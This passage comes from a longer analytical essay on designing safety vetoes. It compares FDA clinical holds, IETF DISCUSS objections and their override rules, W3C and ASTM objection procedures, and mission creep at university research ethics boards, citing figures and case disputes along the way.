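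The FDA can hold trials without an adequate comparison group on many more grounds. It can do so if the trial is drawing patients away from a better-designed one, if the drug is scarce, or if another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. It can also hold a trial if the Commissioner, who heads the agency, decides that it is not "in the public interest". That phrase could cover almost anything, but the FDA can use it only against these trials. If a charter needs an open-ended ground, it is sensible to limit it to one kind of case and reserve the decision for a more senior official.

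### How many trials the FDA holds

In fiscal 2013 the drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and held 125, or 8.9%, during the 30-day review. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical and then toxicology problems. The agency held about the same share of applications for rare diseases as for common ones, and about the same share from companies as from researchers. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year, leaving at most 62, or about 4% of all applications, still on hold. These figures leave out holds on trials already under way and everything at the biologics centre.

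A hold was not necessarily a false block just because the IND later became active, since the sponsor may have removed a dangerous impurity in the meantime. The formulas in the previous section treat every proposal as either safe or unsafe and every block as final. But if the FDA tells the sponsor what to fix, the sponsor can make an unsafe trial safe after some delay.

Later counts point in different directions:

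| What the count covers | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All holds, drug centre | 198 (2012) | 380 (fiscal 2022) |
| New INDs, drug centre | 1,410 (fiscal 2013) | 1,960 (2025) |
| Holds on cell and gene therapies, biologics centre | 147 (2018) | 70 (2022) |
| Share of INDs on hold, biologics centre | 26% (fiscal 2021) | 8.4% (fiscal 2024, to the third quarter) |
| Sponsors' responses to holds | 344 (fiscal 2022) | 239 (fiscal 2025) |

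The hold totals in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) show a 92% rise at the drug centre in a decade. New applications rose by 39% over a slightly longer period, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, although the two application counts may not cover exactly the same categories. Growth in applications therefore probably explains only part of the rise in holds. Stricter reviewers could explain the rest, but so could riskier drugs or more running trials.

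The Wall Street Journal found a smaller rise for the agency as a whole. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) gives the newspaper's averages as 557 holds a year from 2012 to 2016 and 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, and its count for 2022 as 747 by mid-December. The two centres' totals for 2022 were 380 and 115, so the Journal must have counted differently.

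The biologics centre showed the opposite trend. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports that an official there attributed this to early meetings with sponsors, new procedures for imposing holds and better staff training. Those causes are plausible, but the figures do not show whether the centre also allowed more unsafe trials to proceed.

Holds seem to have become less common since 2022, judging by the newest figure, the number of responses to holds. This number is an imperfect guide because some sponsors take a long time to respond and others never do.

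### Signs of mission creep and delay

Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that he thinks the agency now uses holds for more than safety. He recalls that it once waited until phase 3 to ask whether a drug worked. Now, he says, reviewers may start asking questions on the 29th day, and a sponsor can end up submitting something like a miniature marketing application just to begin testing. He also says that some trials never come off hold.

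Under the drug centre's manual, reviewers should generally not raise marketing-type deficiencies at this stage. This shows that the FDA recognises the danger, but not whether its staff follow the advice. An outsider would need years of hold letters, sorted by legal ground, to measure any drift. The 2013 figures cannot be used to measure this because they group holds by scientific discipline.

The FDA's draft guideline *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) also discusses holds where an investigator has seriously broken the rules or submitted false information. This can be a proper safety ground, because someone who falsifies data may well endanger patients. Putting a trial on hold to punish past fraud when nobody is still at risk would be mission creep.

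Late questions can cause delay as well as creep. Scheineson mentions a suspicion that the agency asks them to gain time because its deadline is short. A reviewer who is unsure on day 29 has to let the trial start or hold it, and a hold may look safer. The biologics centre now aims to send its questions by day 21, "as resources allow". In 2023 two members of Congress complained that the centre seemed to be imposing holds over issues that a discussion could have resolved. Peter Marks, who then led the centre, blamed the growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors, incomplete applications and his staff's workload.

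Another delay comes from deciding whether a response is complete, because the 30-day clock does not run for an incomplete one. The drug centre tells the sponsor within 14 days if something is missing, but the biologics centre can take up to 30. A company could therefore wait a month before learning that the clock had never started. For complete responses, the FDA met its deadline 91% of the time in fiscal 2024, and 89% of the time for fiscal 2025 responses due by the end of September 2025.

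Some delay happens before anyone files an application. Sponsors of novel products can ask the FDA for an early discussion called an INTERACT meeting, and requests for these rose from 115 in fiscal 2023 to 217 in fiscal 2025. If the FDA tells a company at such a meeting that its product is not ready, the company may spend another year on animal tests, a delay not included in the hold statistics. The extra tests may help it avoid a hold later, but a falling hold rate does not necessarily mean that trials are starting sooner.

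Holds vary widely in length. Sarepta's gene therapy for muscular dystrophy spent two months on hold in 2018, while a partial hold on bluebird bio's sickle cell therapy lasted a year. The harm depends on the disease, because a year's delay may matter little to a patient who is stable but be too long for one who is dying.

A hold can also do more to a company than delay its trial. The biologics centre used to refuse requests for a special designation for regenerative therapies if the product was on hold. These refusals gave patients no extra protection, because the hold already protected them from the drug. BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026) describes new procedures, in force since March 2026, that depart from this approach.

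### Regenxbio and the question of capture

Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, answered the FDA's questions but also sued the agency in November 2019, over a partial hold on a treatment for one eye disease and a full hold on its use for another. It claimed the agency had given no advance warning and no reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold in January 2020. The lawsuit may have hurried the agency, but the timing alone does not prove it.

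A newer dispute concerns the company's treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* reports that in January 2026 the FDA put the trials of this therapy and a related one on hold after a brain tumour was found in one participant. A decision on whether to allow sales of the Hunter therapy was due soon.

That decision involved a separate power. The FDA rejected the marketing application but changed course in June, and Regenxbio prepared to resubmit it. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, lists this among several reversals of rejections made under former commissioner Marty Makary, some of which had appeared to contradict earlier agreements with companies. The head of gene therapy review left later that month. Gardner (2026), in *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to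 step down*, describes that office as a battleground over how flexible the FDA should be.

In August the FDA halted testing again after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients, according to Alvarado (2026) in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*.

The August hold counts somewhat against two suspicions about the FDA, that it used the January hold as a pretext to obstruct the company and that it reversed itself in June because the company had won it over. The masses make it less likely that the FDA invented its earlier worry about tumours, and the agency was still willing to stop the trials after it had softened on the marketing application. Neither point comes near the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who would want evidence of what the company or its opponents did to influence the decisions.

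Such evidence is hard to find because the public usually learns about a hold from the sponsor. Pink Sheet had to file a freedom of information request even to count the biologics centre's holds. Outsiders without the hold letter cannot compare the FDA's reasons with the closed list of permitted grounds, so the list does less to expose capture than it could. A public summary of each hold, without trade secrets, would help outsiders make this comparison.

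Politicians can influence the people who apply the rules. BioSpace's *Checking in with the FDA* reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., forced Marks to resign in March 2025. Shares in gene therapy companies rallied on news that a later head of the centre, Vinay Prasad, was leaving, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*. Investors evidently expected a new director to treat the same companies differently, which suggests that the written rules give whoever applies them a lot of discretion.

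Only the FDA and the sponsor formally take part in the hold procedure, so rival companies have little room to interfere. They would most likely do so through the rule on trials without an adequate comparison group, under which the FDA may hold a trial of one drug because another looks better. The agency ordinarily uses that rule only to stop new enrolment, so patients already in the trial can keep their treatment.

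### What depends on the FDA's position

A safety committee at a software company could borrow much of the FDA's approach to clinical holds. It could define the grounds for a block by the harm to users, require one named person to sign each block, and hold only the affected feature. It could also tell the engineers within a few days what would get the block lifted.

The default rule, which treats silence as permission, takes more care to copy because it works only if the veto holder can finish its reviews in time. The drug centre received 1,960 applications in 2025, so about 160 were inside their 30-day window at any time. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* reports that the centre's staff shrank by 13% between the end of June and the end of September 2025. If reviewers left at the same rate, those who stayed had about 15% more work each. A committee with one part-time reviewer would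 fall behind much sooner, and would then have to let proposals through unread or block them to gain time. To avoid this, it could review fewer kinds of decision or allow itself one short extension with written reasons.

The FDA also has a right to information. Sponsors must report certain serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and the agency can terminate an IND if they fail to do so. A company committee with well-designed grounds and deadlines could still miss a danger if it hears only what the project team chooses to tell it.

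Sponsors have another reason to cooperate, since the FDA will later decide whether they can sell the drug, which gives even its non-binding advice some weight. But its authority over trials ends at the US border. Fierce Biotech's *IND* reports that Denali, a biotechnology company, still intended to apply to run a trial in Europe after the FDA put a clinical hold on its planned phase 1 trial in late 2025. A private committee's authority may end at a subsidiary or a contractor, so its charter should name everyone who has to obey a block.

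## Writing the override rule (blocking objections in internet standards bodies)

A sponsor that disagrees with an FDA clinical hold has to ask the FDA to reconsider, or sue. Where several people of equal rank can each block a decision, a charter can let the others set one person's block aside. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has two written rules for this, and it publishes enough of its ballots and arguments for outsiders to see how the rules work.

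### How the IETF approves a standard

A working group drafts each IETF standard, on a subject such as routing traffic or encrypting web connections, and the group's chairs decide when it has reached "rough consensus". *HTTP Cookies* explains that rough consensus requires the group to listen to every view but not to follow all of them. The draft then goes to the whole IETF for comment, and finally to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG).

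Each member of the IESG, called an area director, oversees a field such as security or routing. Area directors review 7 to 14 documents every two weeks, or roughly 200 to 400 pages, according to the IESG's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022). Most of them are reading any given document for the first time. The IESG considers this useful because the engineers who later build products from the standard will also be new to it.

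Each IESG member takes a position on the document. "Yes" means the member has read it and supports it. "No Objection" can mean that the member found no problem, or that the subject is outside the member's expertise and the member trusts a colleague. A member who abstains withholds support but does not block the document. A DISCUSS blocks the document until the member who entered it is satisfied or the IESG overrides it.

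Under the IESG's ballot procedures (2025), a standard needs at least one Yes, no DISCUSS, and a Yes or No Objection from two-thirds of the members who have no conflict of interest. Members who stay silent therefore make approval harder. An informational or experimental document needs one Yes and no DISCUSS, so silence doesn't count against it. The default is stricter for the documents that matter more, much as the FDA reverses its own default for emergency research.

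A member who enters a DISCUSS must post the reasons at the same time. Under the IETF's guidance for area directors, the reasons should be clear and actionable, preferably with a suggested fix. Many DISCUSSes are mild. A DISCUSS can simply mean "I think we need to talk about this", and some end when the authors explain something the member had misunderstood.

### Reasons that may and may not block

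A DISCUSS is broader than a safety veto. A member can raise one over technical defects in a document, including security flaws, ambiguous wording and missing references, or to object that a working group skipped a step in the process.

What makes it useful to someone drafting a safety veto is that the IESG also wrote down reasons that may not block. Nottingham (2023), in *DISCUSS Criteria*, reproduces both lists, which include these examples:

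| A member may block because | A member may not block because |
| --- | --- |
| The specification would create serious security holes | The member prefers another approach, when both are technically sound |
| Wide use would damage the internet, for example by congesting it | The style is poor |
| Products built from the specification probably would not work together | The member suspects a problem and promises to explain it later |

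The list of permitted reasons is explicitly not exhaustive. The FDA did the reverse for phase 1 trials, with a closed list of permitted grounds and no list of forbidden ones. An open list lets a reviewer stop an unforeseen danger, while the forbidden reasons rule out expected misuses. The harbour's charter could likewise let the safety officer hold a ship for any danger to life, but never for noise, ticket prices or the look of the ship.

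Members may not block a document because they only suspect a problem. They should instead ask for a deferral, which gives them one more meeting cycle to read the document, an option FDA reviewers don't have. Members also may not raise new issues about unchanged text they have already reviewed, because the same person can find something different at every reading.

The rules also offer some protection against capture. A member may consult outsiders but may not paste an outsider's review into a DISCUSS unless the member understands it and can defend it. A company that wants to stop a rival's protocol therefore has to persuade a member of its argument, not just find one willing to forward it.

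The lists have barely changed. *DISCUSS Criteria in IESG Review* (Peterson, Mankin and Wasserman, 2006) gave 12 reasons that justify a block and 10 that do not. Nottingham's copy has the same 12 and adds one forbidden reason, a flaw in the older protocol that a small update builds on. The older protocol would stay in use even if a member blocked the update.

A list of forbidden grounds for objection works best against members who stray from the rules unintentionally. A member who merely dislikes a design can usually find an ambiguous sentence in the document and object to that. The list still helps, because the authors can fix the sentence and ask the member to clear the DISCUSS.

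### When one member objects alone

The IESG adopted the simpler of its two overrides in late 2008 (IETF 2009). The member who sponsors a document can put it on the agenda of a second meeting. The document is then approved if only one DISCUSS remains, no other member has supported that DISCUSS, and the document otherwise has enough votes. Another member can keep the DISCUSS in force by writing a line of support in the ballot comments.

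The override depends only on whether the objector can persuade one colleague, which is the compromise suggested earlier for a three-person committee. Nobody has to show that the objection was wrong, or even that it fell outside the criteria.

The other override, called the alternate ballot, is for deadlocks. The IESG's chair can order every member without a conflict of interest to read the document by a set date and vote yes or no. Approval needs yes votes from two-thirds of these members and no more than two votes against. A document that fails goes back to its working group, which may revise it, lower its status or drop it.

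The limit of two votes against is almost always the stricter condition. If 15 members vote and two say no, 13 have said yes, well above the 10 that two-thirds requires. With six or more voters, the two-thirds condition matters only if some members fail to vote. In practice, three determined members can block a document. Two can keep a DISCUSS in place at the second meeting but will lose an alternate ballot if everyone else votes yes.

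### The crank and the expert

An override rule must let a group overrule a crank but not a lone expert who is right. Neither IETF rule provides a direct way to distinguish them, so both rely on the expert being more persuasive.

Suppose the IESG has 15 members, as it did in 2013, and each of the objector's 14 colleagues judges independently. If each has a 1% chance of supporting a bad objection, it gains at least one supporter about 13% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of recognizing that an expert's objection is right, it gains at least one supporter about 77% of the time. In this example, the lone-DISCUSS rule removes most bad objections but also overrides nearly a quarter of the good ones.

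The alternate ballot makes both the crank and the expert less likely to succeed, because the objector needs two more votes. The crank succeeds less than 1% of the time and the expert about 42%. But everyone has to read the document first. If reading it doubles each colleague's chance of seeing the expert's point, from 10% to 20%, the expert succeeds about 80% of the time.

Under the lone-DISCUSS rule, by contrast, people who have not read a document can override someone who has, because a No Objection position may mean only that they trust the sponsor. The IESG reduces this risk by having more than one specialist in some fields. In 2025 it had two security directors, so either could ask the other to check an objection. A committee with only one toxicologist or one security engineer has no such safeguard.

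Compulsory reading takes a lot of effort, and the IESG does not order it lightly. A safety committee could get much of the benefit with less effort by requiring one qualified person, with no stake in the project, to read the objection and explain in writing why it fails. This review matters most when a mistake would be irreversible. A flawed protocol can often be corrected later, but messages it failed to protect may already have been exposed.

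Both overrides also depend on someone starting them. If neither the sponsor nor the chair acts, the document can sit in what the IETF's guidance calls limbo. This is most likely when several members have deep technical concerns and the authors disagree or have lost interest. The IESG's criteria prevent one kind of limbo by requiring a departing member's successor to promptly review each of that member's open DISCUSSes and either adopt it or clear it.

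### Who enforces the forbidden list

As soon as the IESG circulated the draft criteria, Scott Bradner, who edited the IETF's rules on its standards process, welcomed them but saw no way to enforce them. In the email thread *When to DISCUSS?* (2005), he asked how the IESG would tell a member who blocked for a forbidden reason to back off. He thought the IESG could look at the stated reasons and agree on whether they were legitimate, without going through the alternate ballot.

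One reply was to wait and see whether a problem arose before designing a new process. Another was that a member might quickly reconsider if a couple of colleagues asked "Really?", and that the public could see and criticise doubtful DISCUSSes.

Peer pressure probably stops many weak objections, because the members have to work together every fortnight. It is less reliable when the objector is stubborn or has bad habits that colleagues share. Kumari (2021), in *Handling IESG ballot positions*, mentions another remedy, recalling the member, but that is far too drastic for one improper DISCUSS.

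Bradner's suggestion deserves more attention from people who design safety vetoes. Someone ruling on scope decides only whether the charter allows the stated reason for an objection. That takes no expertise in the danger itself, so a lawyer or a retired judge could do it in a day. They would reject an objection to a ferry's colour at once, but would keep the block in place for an expert worried about its hull until someone examined the hull.

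A related complaint is that the IESG wrote the limits on its own power. A contributor to *"Discuss" criteria* (2006) argued that the whole IETF should approve the criteria, since their purpose was to hold IESG members to account. Nottingham revived the issue in a 2023 draft that copied the criteria almost word for word and proposed putting them under the community's control.

In an exchange that October, he pointed out that the IESG had decided when to write and update the criteria and what they would finally contain. Brian Carpenter (2023), in *GENAREA @ IETF 118*, replied that the public had commented in 2005 and 2006 and that the text had changed as a result, though there was never a formal call for consensus. Carpenter supported community involvement but wanted the IESG to take an active part. Both points are reasonable, since the people who use a veto know which rules are workable but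 also have an interest in keeping them loose.

Nottingham's draft expired in January 2024. The IESG's list of statements still shows its own criteria, dated May 2014, as active.

### How often members block and for how long

Blocking is routine at the IETF. Brian Carpenter (2015), in *DISCUSS percentage question*, forwarded a count Bill Fenner had made ten years earlier. Of 211 standards and best-practice documents the IESG had approved since August 2004, 149 (about 71%) had drawn at least one DISCUSS. By comparison, the FDA's drug centre put about 9% of new applications on hold in 2013.

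A block this common would paralyse most organisations if it were final. None of the blocks in Fenner's count were final, but the count includes only documents that eventually passed, so it cannot show how many documents a DISCUSS stopped permanently.

Most of the changes made in late review may well be worth the trouble. The IETF's *Balancing the Process* (2013) reports that at least 90% of documents change during the final stages, and it considers the vast majority of those changes necessary. It also describes the process as painful, with late surprises and old compromises reopened, sometimes in talks that bypassed the working group. The view that the changes were necessary comes from one longtime participant, and nobody seems to have tested it by asking independent engineers to compare the drafts before and after review.

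A harsher critic, quoted in *Qualitative Analysis of IETF and IESG trends* (2008), complained that the number of outstanding DISCUSSes was growing, and that members who could not convince a working group used the threat of a DISCUSS to get their way. Successful threats don't appear in the statistics, because the authors give in before anyone votes. The same month, someone appealed against a DISCUSS on a revision of the main email standard. In that dispute, recorded in *Appeal against IESG blocking DISCUSS on draft-klensin-rfc2821bis* (2008), Bernard Aboba observed that the IESG could count DISCUSSes but not how many struck the community as late surprises.

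Few figures are available on how long a DISCUSS takes to resolve. According to the criteria, it commonly takes weeks or months, because authors have to publish a revision and the member has to check it. Jari Arkko, who kept *IESG and AD Statistics*, noted that some problematic documents took three years or more to fix. He warned against using delays to rate members, since a slow member may be inefficient or rightly resisting bad ideas.

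The IETF's *IESG discuss positions* at least lets anyone see which DISCUSSes are open, who holds them and how many days old they are. The FDA publishes nothing comparable about its holds. A public list like this takes almost no effort to maintain and makes it embarrassing to forget a block.

The IESG rarely uses its overrides. The IETF's wiki lists one case since 2015, a lone DISCUSS that lapsed under the 2008 rule in November 2017, and no alternate ballots. Members may clear weak objections because they know they would lose. Authors may also accept changes they consider pointless because a small edit is quicker than a second meeting. The record fits both explanations, but if the second is right, the override protects authors less than it appears to.

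### Formal objections at the World Wide Web Consortium

For many years, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, let one person override objections. Anyone taking part could file a formal objection, and the director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, decided whether it should stop the standard.

In July 2017 he approved Encrypted Media Extensions, which lets browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected because US law can expose people to lawsuits for breaking copy protection, even when they are looking for security flaws. It wanted W3C members to promise not to sue such researchers. After the approval, it forced a vote of the members, the first appeal of its kind at the W3C, and lost 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. The group resigned from the W3C when the standard came out that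 September.

Leaving out abstentions, 65.5% of the votes were in favour, so a two-thirds requirement would have changed the outcome. The objection was hard to classify because it concerned the legal danger to people who test the software, not a defect in the specification. A charter that allows only objections about technical flaws would exclude it, even though a law that discourages people from reporting flaws could make users less safe.

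In 2022, Google, Apple and Mozilla objected to a proposed W3C standard for decentralized identifiers, a way for people to prove who they are online without relying on a central registry. Their main objection was that the standard left the methods for looking up an identifier to others, so different systems might not work together. Mozilla also objected to the energy that some blockchain-based methods use. The W3C overruled the objections in the director's name but told the working group to develop standard methods in its next phase. An override can let a proposal through while acting on part of the objection.

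In 2023 the W3C gave these decisions to a council of its chief executive and the members of its standing technical and advisory boards. The council seeks consensus but can decide by simple majority if it doesn't reach one. It must explain its decision in a written report, which can include a minority opinion. The W3C no longer depends on one trusted founder, whose successor might have had less authority or worse judgement, but each objection now takes up more people's time.

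### Negative votes at ASTM

At ASTM International, which publishes standards for materials and products from steel to playground equipment, a member who votes against a draft must give a written reason. The responsible subcommittee must then address that vote, even if everyone else is in favour. If it finds the objection persuasive, the draft goes back for revision and another ballot. To proceed over the objection, the subcommittee must decide by a two-thirds majority that the vote is unpersuasive or unrelated to the ballot, and record its reasons.

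A lone ASTM expert gets a hearing without needing an ally, while an IETF objector whose DISCUSS lapses may never get one. But to keep the draft blocked, the ASTM expert must win over more than a third of those voting, which means 11 votes in a subcommittee where 30 people vote. An IETF area director needs one supporter for the objection to survive the second meeting.

Even a crank's objections must be answered every time, which can take up many meetings. The people who judge objections also include those who wrote the draft. A safety veto could keep the duty to answer objections but let people outside the project judge them.

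### Persistent objectors and post-quantum encryption

A dispute that began in 2025 shows what happens when expert objectors have no veto and refuse to give up. It concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Future quantum computers could read messages recorded today, but a newer method called ML-KEM should resist them. The IETF's TLS working group had one draft that used ML-KEM alone and another, called a "hybrid", that combined it with an older method. The hybrid stays secure if either method fails, whereas with ML-KEM alone, a newly discovered flaw would expose every session an attacker had recorded.

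In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein challenged the working group's decision to adopt the ML-KEM-only version. He argued that the group's chairs had made procedural errors and were wrong to find consensus. He took the complaint to the chairs, then to the security directors, and then to the IESG.

The IESG's response under the same title (2025) came 50 days after Bernstein's appeal. It found no process failure by the security directors, both of whom recused themselves, and declined to rule directly on the chairs' decision. The IESG answered a second appeal in 16 days. On his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), Bernstein complained that a security director's review of the decision didn't make clear what the director meant by "consensus".

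None of these appeals stopped the draft. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi (2026), wanted the chairs to treat an objection as blocking, but David Adrian replied, "Rough consensus is not veto-based." The objectors did slow the draft down. Marin Ivezic (2026), a consultant, reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs found no consensus to publish after a first call for comments ended in December 2025. An opponent writing in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* put the second round at 22 to 21 against publication.

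After a third round, in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to release further analysis. Ivezic thinks the working group reached a defensible answer but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining how they chose the people it counted. That criticism is fair, because giving more weight to qualified people is a sensible way to separate experts from cranks only if outsiders can check who counted as qualified.

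The objectors also won some changes. The July draft added a warning about random numbers and a note that the IETF makes no statement about whether the ML-KEM-only method is suitable. One earlier critic said a previous revision had resolved his technical objections. Meanwhile, the IESG approved the hybrid version as a proposed standard.

The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) put the ML-KEM-only draft before the whole IETF on 30 July as an informational document. It therefore needs only one Yes and no DISCUSS, and the two-thirds threshold does not apply. The written criteria also focus on standards and best-practice documents, so they give less guidance on when a member may block this one. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the label to avoid scrutiny, but whoever writes a charter should check whether relabelling a proposal makes it easier to approve.

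Even under these criteria, a member could argue that relying on ML-KEM alone might be a serious security weakness, which is a permitted reason to block. Another could argue that it might be one of two technically sound approaches, in which case preferring the other is a forbidden reason. The objectors thought it reckless to remove a second layer of protection that adds little overhead, though they did not claim that anyone had broken ML-KEM. A veto over unproven dangers needs a ground that specifies how much safety margin people may give up, because a list of defects cannot determine that.

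Blocking publication might have achieved less than either side hoped. Another contributor to *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* doubted that blocking publication would stop people from using ML-KEM alone, because OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already supported that option, though not by default. Unlike a clinical hold, which stops a trial, a DISCUSS only withholds the IETF's approval from a document.

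The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against IESG decisions, has since required appellants to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought (IAB, 2026). This is a modest way to handle persistent objectors, as it lets them continue but makes each appeal specific enough to answer.

### Types of override compared

| Override | Who decides | Majority | What they must find | Record |
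| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IETF, lone DISCUSS lapses | The other IESG members, by not supporting it | No separate vote; one supporter saves the block | Nothing about the objection itself | Public ballot and the objector's reasons |
| IETF, alternate ballot | All IESG members without a conflict of interest | Two-thirds in favour and at most two against | That the document should be approved | Yes or no votes; no duty to give reasons |
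| W3C director, before 2023 | One person | None | That the objection should not stop the standard | Written decision |
| W3C members' appeal, 2017 | Member organisations | Simple majority | That the standard should go ahead | Vote totals |
| W3C council, since 2023 | Chief executive and two standing boards | Consensus, or a simple majority if that fails | That the objection should not be upheld | Written report, with any minority opinion |
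| ASTM negative vote | The subcommittee responsible | Two-thirds | That the objection is unpersuasive or unrelated | Written reasons for each vote set aside |
| Ruling on scope, as Bradner suggested | Colleagues, or an outsider such as a retired judge | For the charter to set | That the stated reason is not a permitted ground | Short published ruling |

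## Keeping the scope from widening (research ethics boards)

A US university may stop a study that its research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), has approved, but it may not go ahead with one that the board has refused. Because university officials cannot correct a wrongful refusal, it matters a great deal that the board keeps to its job. Federal rules define that job in writing and name something that falls outside it. Yet many boards now review, amend and delay research that poses little danger to anyone.

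### The abuses behind the rules

From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed several hundred poor Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the untreated disease did to them. The doctors misled the men about their illness and kept penicillin from them after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. They published findings in medical journals for decades, and the study stopped only in 1972, after a journalist publicized it more widely. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 ethically doubtful studies, many of them from leading institutions.

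That year the Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it paid for. Congress wrote IRBs into law in 1974. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, known as the Common Rule.

The case for a veto was strong. The harm was grave and often permanent, and an outsider who read the plan could have seen it coming. Liability offered little protection, because people who don't know they are in an experiment can't sue over it. Publication doesn't reliably stop an abuse either, since doctors could read about the Tuskegee study for years while it continued.

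### What a board must find

East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* reproduces the Common Rule's tests. A board may approve a study only if it finds that:

- the researchers have kept the risks as low as a sound design allows
- the remaining risks are reasonable, given the likely benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge
- the choice of subjects is fair
- the researchers will obtain and document informed consent, unless the board may waive it
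- the plan protects privacy and, where appropriate, monitors safety as results come in
- people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners, have extra safeguards.

An IRB therefore starts from a much stronger position than an FDA official considering a clinical hold.

| | FDA clinical hold | IRB review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If nobody acts | A new trial may start | The study may not start |
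| Deadline | 30 days | None in the Common Rule |
| Burden of proof | The FDA must identify a permitted reason to stop | The board must find that the study passes every test |
| Who can lift a block | The FDA, or a court | An IRB |

Section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), "Review by institution", contains the one-way override. It protects the board from the people most likely to pressure it. Universities gain money and prestige from research, so an official who could overrule the board would sometimes be tempted to, as NASA's managers were tempted to overrule their engineers.

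More safe studies are blocked because university officials can reject a study the board has approved but can't approve one it has refused. Suppose a board wrongly refuses 10% of safe studies, and officials independently refuse 5% of the safe studies it approves. Together they block 14.5% of safe studies. The board must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, but the same people hear the response. A university could probably reduce wrongful refusals without weakening the protection by letting a second board rehear refused studies, since the rule only prevents officials from approving a study that no board has approved.

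Under the Common Rule, a board judging risk should also not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. For example, it should not block a study of rent control on the grounds that the findings might persuade a city to abolish the policy.

### Why the written limits did not hold

That limit is easy to get around. A board that dislikes the policies a study of policing might lead to can't cite them as a reason to reject it, but it is allowed to ask whether the interviews would distress officers, whether the design is sound, or whether the knowledge is important enough. An experiment in the 1980s found that boards were more likely to reject politically sensitive proposals. Nobody outside the board rules on whether its stated reason was within its remit, a job Bradner wanted someone to do at the IETF.

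Loose wording lets boards widen their scope, and the best-known explanation of why they would want to is *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects* (2005), usually called the Illinois White Paper, by C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois. It popularised the phrase "mission creep" for IRBs and traced the problem mostly to incentives.

Fear of punishment is the most powerful of these. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins board had approved. The federal government briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, as it had already done at Duke and elsewhere on much the same scale. The Hopkins board had approved a study it should have stopped, and a regulator that never punished anyone would soon lose its authority. But other universities could see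 that missing a single danger might shut down their research, and that they would face no penalty for requiring unnecessary reviews.

If a shutdown would hurt the university 10,000 times as much as one unnecessary review, it makes sense for an administrator to require review of a harmless survey whenever skipping it carries more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shutdown. Fear of lawsuits similarly encourages unnecessary review. It can also lead to consent forms written to protect against liability, which are longer and harder for subjects to follow.

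Boards also came to review research that the rules exempt. The Common Rule has always exempted many surveys and interviews, but it did not specify who decides whether a study qualifies. Federal officials advised against letting researchers decide for themselves, so most had to apply for an exemption, and the application became a review of its own. Many universities also promised to apply the federal rules to all their research, whoever paid for it.

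The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) objected to this in *Research on Human Subjects* (2006). It proposed exempting research on competent adults that consists only of surveys, interviews or observation in public places. The exemption would have no conditions, and no board would need to confirm it. The risk is that a researcher may misjudge a study. An interview about drug dealing or domestic violence, for example, can endanger someone if the notes leak. The AAUP's proposal works only if such cases are rare or researchers handle them well, and neither is certain.

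Paperwork grows because an inspector can easily check whether a file contains a signed form, but can't easily check whether the board thought hard about a danger. The Illinois White Paper criticized the system for rewarding attention to procedure and documentation over difficult ethical questions. A board that responds to those rewards can become both slower and less protective, because its members have less time for the few studies that might kill someone.

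A university's reputation is not among the tests for approval, but most board members are usually the university's own staff, who know which studies would embarrass it. Officials who fear bad publicity can use the one-way override to refuse a study openly, in their own names, but it is more comfortable for them to let the ethics board find a problem with the consent form. A charter could discourage this by requiring managers to sign any block made for commercial or reputational reasons, and by forbidding them to send such concerns to the veto holder.

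Nothing counters these pressures. Researchers cannot appeal to an outside body, and they may hesitate to complain because the same board will judge their next study. The board has no deadline, and delays do not harm its members. Boards can work faster when they choose to. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* found that they reviewed pandemic studies first, held additional meetings and set up special panels. They could also use faster review routes for the vast majority of these studies. Some of the usual delay therefore reflects the boards' priorities, although moving some studies ahead may delay others.

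The critics' reports explain how mission creep happens better than they measure its extent. They may also not be impartial, since they were written by academics, who have to fill in the boards' forms. But enough letters survive from one case for an outsider to follow the process almost step by step.

### The Michigan checklist

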